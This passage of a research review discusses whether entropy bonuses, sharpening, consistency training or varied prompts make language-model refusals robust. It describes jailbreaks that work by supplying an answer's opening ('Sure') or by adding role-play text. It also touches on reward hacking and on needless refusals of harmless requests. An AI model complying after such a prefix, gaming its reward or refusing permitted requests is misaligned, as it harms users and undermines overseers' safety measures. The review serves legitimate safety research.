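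Two models can refuse equally often and still differ on the confusion score, but the score is a questionable measure of inconsistency. It rises when a model processes the refused and accepted prompts more differently, yet a model is most clearly inconsistent when it makes different decisions on nearly identical prompts. The score's components also come from each model's internals, which may have different scales. The share of paraphrase groups in which a model refuses some prompts and accepts others would be easier to interpret.

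Automatic judges can be sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that scores the safety of answers, on differently worded refusals. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 0.98 on average, but on at least one prompt its score differed by 0.96 from that of a longer refusal. An evaluator who relied on such a judge could mistake a change in how a model words its refusals for a change in whether it refuses.

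### The theoretical case for broader policies

The main argument that broader policies are more robust comes from robotics. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

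In another task, the robot inserted a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Only the policy trained with the bonus succeeded when they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimeters, and neither policy succeeded with larger shifts.

Eysenbach and Levine prove two results about this protection. The first concerns changes in the reward. For a choice among a finite number of answers and a bonus weight of 1, suppose an adversary may replace the reward $r$ with any $\tilde r$ that satisfies

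$$\log \sum_y e^{\,r(y) - \tilde r(y)} \le \varepsilon$$

The worst average reward the policy $\pi$ can then receive is

$$\min_{\tilde r}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

Training for reward plus entropy therefore also maximizes the worst-case reward. If two answers both have a reward of 1 and $\varepsilon = \log 2$, the reward of a policy that always gives the same answer can fall to 0.31, while a policy that splits evenly between the two is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1.

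The second result concerns changes in how the environment responds to actions. It requires positive rewards and training on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the original. The range of changes it covers is at least as large as the policy's entropy. In the experiments, only relatively large entropy bonuses made the policy robust to these changes.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that training with an entropy bonus can solve any problem of robustness to changed rewards if it uses the right reward. But the reward in the proof is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so developers would need to know that policy before they could train for it.

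### Do the conditions hold for language models?

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. The reward result requires every action to have a nonzero probability, which is true of a language model's tokens unless the software excludes unlikely ones. A checker that gives zero for a wrong answer violates the requirement that rewards be positive, but developers could add a small constant to every reward.

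The number of possible answers is a bigger problem. The set of altered rewards includes the original reward only if $\varepsilon$ is at least the logarithm of that number. In the earlier example of 100-token answers, the logarithm was about 1,192, so a policy that always gives the same answer could then lose up to 1,192 units of reward. A policy with two equally likely options at every token has an entropy of 69 nats, which reduces this worst-case loss by only 6%. Changing the weight of the bonus rescales both losses by the same factor, so the reduction is still 6%.

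The theorem about the environment doesn't cover paraphrased prompts, because it assumes a fixed starting point and a new prompt changes that starting point. When a model writes a single answer, the environment only adds each chosen token to the text. The theory fits agents better, since a tool may fail and an agent that has learned several ways to finish a task may still finish it.

Variety also helps the robot because several routes reach the goal, but a language model that refuses a dangerous request 70% of the time gains nothing from responding differently the other 30%. Raising the temperature after training also has different effects from training with a bonus. When Eysenbach and Levine added random noise to an ordinary policy, it got around a new obstacle but also strayed into areas with heavy penalties. The policy trained with a bonus was less random near those areas.

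Çağatan and Akgün directly tested whether an entropy bonus protects language models against a flawed reward, and found that it did not prevent over-optimization.

### Limiting drift in the probability of prompts

In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities a language model assigns to its training prompts drift during GRPO, even when a KL penalty keeps its answers close to the reference model's. Their method, environmental regularization, penalizes this drift instead of changes in the answers. It also gives more weight to prompts that are likely under the reference model.

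Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,500 mathematics problems and tested at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. The method's accuracy averaged 33.6% across six tests and all temperatures, compared with 27.4% for GRPO with the usual penalty. The table gives accuracy on Math-500 for the two parts of the method separately.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy, temperatures up to 1 | Accuracy, temperatures 1.2 to 1.5 |
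|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 0.51 | 68.8% | 12.5% |
| GRPO with prompt weights added | 0.28 | 76.1% | 23.8% |
| Penalty on prompt drift only | 0.57 | 80.9% | 38.0% |
| Full method | 0.42 | 78.7% | 37.9% |

Entropy did not predict the model's accuracy at a high temperature. The last two policies had almost the same accuracy there despite different entropies, and the full method did much better than ordinary GRPO with a less random policy.

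The full method's benefit at high temperature depended on the model. When the temperature rose from 1 to 1.5, the 32B model's score fell from 81.2% to 25.2% with GRPO, but only from 83.6% to 80.8% with the full method. The 7B model's score fell to 0.4% with GRPO and 8.6% with the full method.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the average gap between training and test accuracy fell from 6.47 to 3.14 percentage points. The accuracies they list for the same six checkpoints give smaller gaps, of about 5.3 and 1.4 points, but the gap still falls. Much of GRPO's gap comes from its last checkpoint, where test accuracy was 58.4% or 66.2%, depending on how the software divided the model among processors.

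The paper attributes the gap to reward hacking but identifies no exploit, and ordinary overfitting could also explain the gap. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the method would make refusals or honesty more robust.

In a longer GRPO run, accuracy fell at high temperatures after about 400 steps and later fell at all temperatures. Developers could therefore test at high temperature to detect a decline early, even if they plan to use the model at a low one.

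### Sharpening toward refusal

Few studies vary entropy or temperature and then measure aligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Safety Instincts*. They trained models to be less random and tested them against jailbreaks. They had noticed that models wrote refusals with lower entropy than harmful answers, with averages of 0.48 and 1.16 per token for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, rewarding answers for low average entropy on 15,000 prompts without safety labels.

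The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of jailbreak.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 88.3% | 86.1% | 87.9% |
| RLHF | 87.8% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| DPO | 98.2% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Reward for low entropy | 99.1% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

Sharpening made these models more robust because it concentrated them on refusals, which already tended to have low entropy. That tendency had many exceptions. If the entropies were normally distributed with equal variance, a random harmful answer would have higher entropy than a random safe one about 76% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Llama-3.2-3B. In a model whose compliant answers had lower entropy than its refusals, the same reward would strengthen compliance.

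The study doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. It had no version trained toward higher entropy, and DPO did almost as well without an entropy reward. The main comparison also leaves out harmless requests that look dangerous. The trained models kept their scores on mathematics, coding and general instructions, so they don't refuse everything, but they may refuse more harmless requests than before.

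### Training for the same answer to different prompts

Consistency training aims to make a model behave the same way across variations of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each clean prompt with a version that added something irrelevant, such as a role-play instruction or a user's mistaken opinion. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to the altered prompt with the answer it had given to the clean one. A second method trained the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean one.

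The jailbreak data included only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on its own answers cut the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. The evaluation included kinds of jailbreak not covered in training.

The added robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On average across two attack tests and two tests of harmless requests, 5.7% of attacks succeeded against the model trained on answers, and it answered 75.5% of harmless requests. For the model trained on activations, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. The harmless sets had only 191 prompts in total, so the averages for harmless requests are imprecise. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

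They suggest that training on specific answers may lower the entropy of the model's responses, because its refusals seemed less varied than those of the activation-trained model. They did not measure the entropy. If they are right, the method reduces variation both within and between prompts, and the results can't show how much of the protection comes from each reduction.

They also warn that the method can make a model consistently unsafe. In the paraphrase example with greedy decoding, using the third wording as the clean prompt would teach the model to comply with all three, which would reduce the variance between prompts from 0.222 to zero.

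### Beyond the first few tokens

Some jailbreaks work by changing how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. If an attacker can write the start of the answer, or get the model to begin with "Sure", the model may then be unlikely to refuse.

Sharpening can make a model safer on a plain request but more dangerous when an attacker supplies the start of its answer, which widens the gap between the two cases. Suppose a model starts with "Sorry" and refuses 99% of the time, but complies 95% of the time if its answer starts with "Sure". If a single token determines each choice, a temperature of 0.5 raises the refusal rate on the plain request to 99.99% and the compliance rate after "Sure" to 99.7%.

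Developers can train a model to resist unsafe content later in its answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with standard DPO by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Staged training produced about three times as much total suppression. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Models trained this way were also better at resisting attacks that supplied the opening of the answer. The token measurements used requests similar to the training data, so they don't show that the deeper effect carries over to unfamiliar topics.

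A model's activations may contain information about harm that its next-token probabilities don't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations on the answer's own tokens did, and the separation increased as the answer grew longer. Lowering the temperature would not use this information.

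### Varied answers or varied prompts?

Developers could seek robustness by preserving variety in a model's answers or by training on more varied prompts. The evidence for the first approach is weak. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measured how entropy during training on mathematics correlated with average performance on two unfamiliar kinds of task. Higher entropy went with worse results on coding (a correlation of −0.89) and better results on instruction following (+0.63).

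The same paper suggests that varied prompts help preserve varied answers. Models trained on less varied sets of problems usually ended with lower entropy, even when the sets were the same size. Accuracy was less sensitive to the amount of data, and training on about 600 problems gave similar results to training on 17,000.

Varying the wording of refusals in the training data makes a model somewhat more likely to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found this improvement after replacing a stock refusal with 15 phrasings while keeping the explanation that followed. Removing the refusal statement and training on the explanation alone worked better. When the refusal statement is included, a model may learn to associate alarming words with a refusal instead of learning why a request is dangerous.

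Carefully chosen prompts address that association more directly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models on pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. Adding these pairs sharply reduced needless refusals on pairs the models had not seen, while refusals of the harmful versions stayed high.

These pairs complement consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore differences between prompts that shouldn't affect its decision. A model trained only to ignore differences might refuse both a request for a poison and a question about how to store it safely, and the pairs teach it to tell such prompts apart. Training with an entropy bonus doesn't teach a model which differences should affect its decision.

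### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the entropy of the answers and the variety of the training prompts, so they can't show which matters more for aligned behavior. A direct test could start from one model and train six versions. Three would be trained on a single wording of each request and three on many wordings. Within each group, one version would have an entropy bonus, one an entropy penalty and one neither.

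The researchers would then test each version on dangerous and harmless requests about unfamiliar topics. With 400 requests, ten wordings of each, and 20 samples per wording at each of four temperatures, this would require 320,000 answers per version. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) provides a suitable analysis that separates the variance due to the request, the wording and repeated sampling at each temperature. The analysis requires every wording of a request to ask for the same thing, so people would need to check the paraphrases.

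The versions being compared should also have the same average refusal rate, because a model that refuses 99% of the time has a total variance of at most 0.01 and would look consistent even if all its failures to refuse came from the same wording. If broader answers make refusals more robust to new wordings, the entropy bonus should lower the variance between wordings even in the version that saw only one wording of each request.
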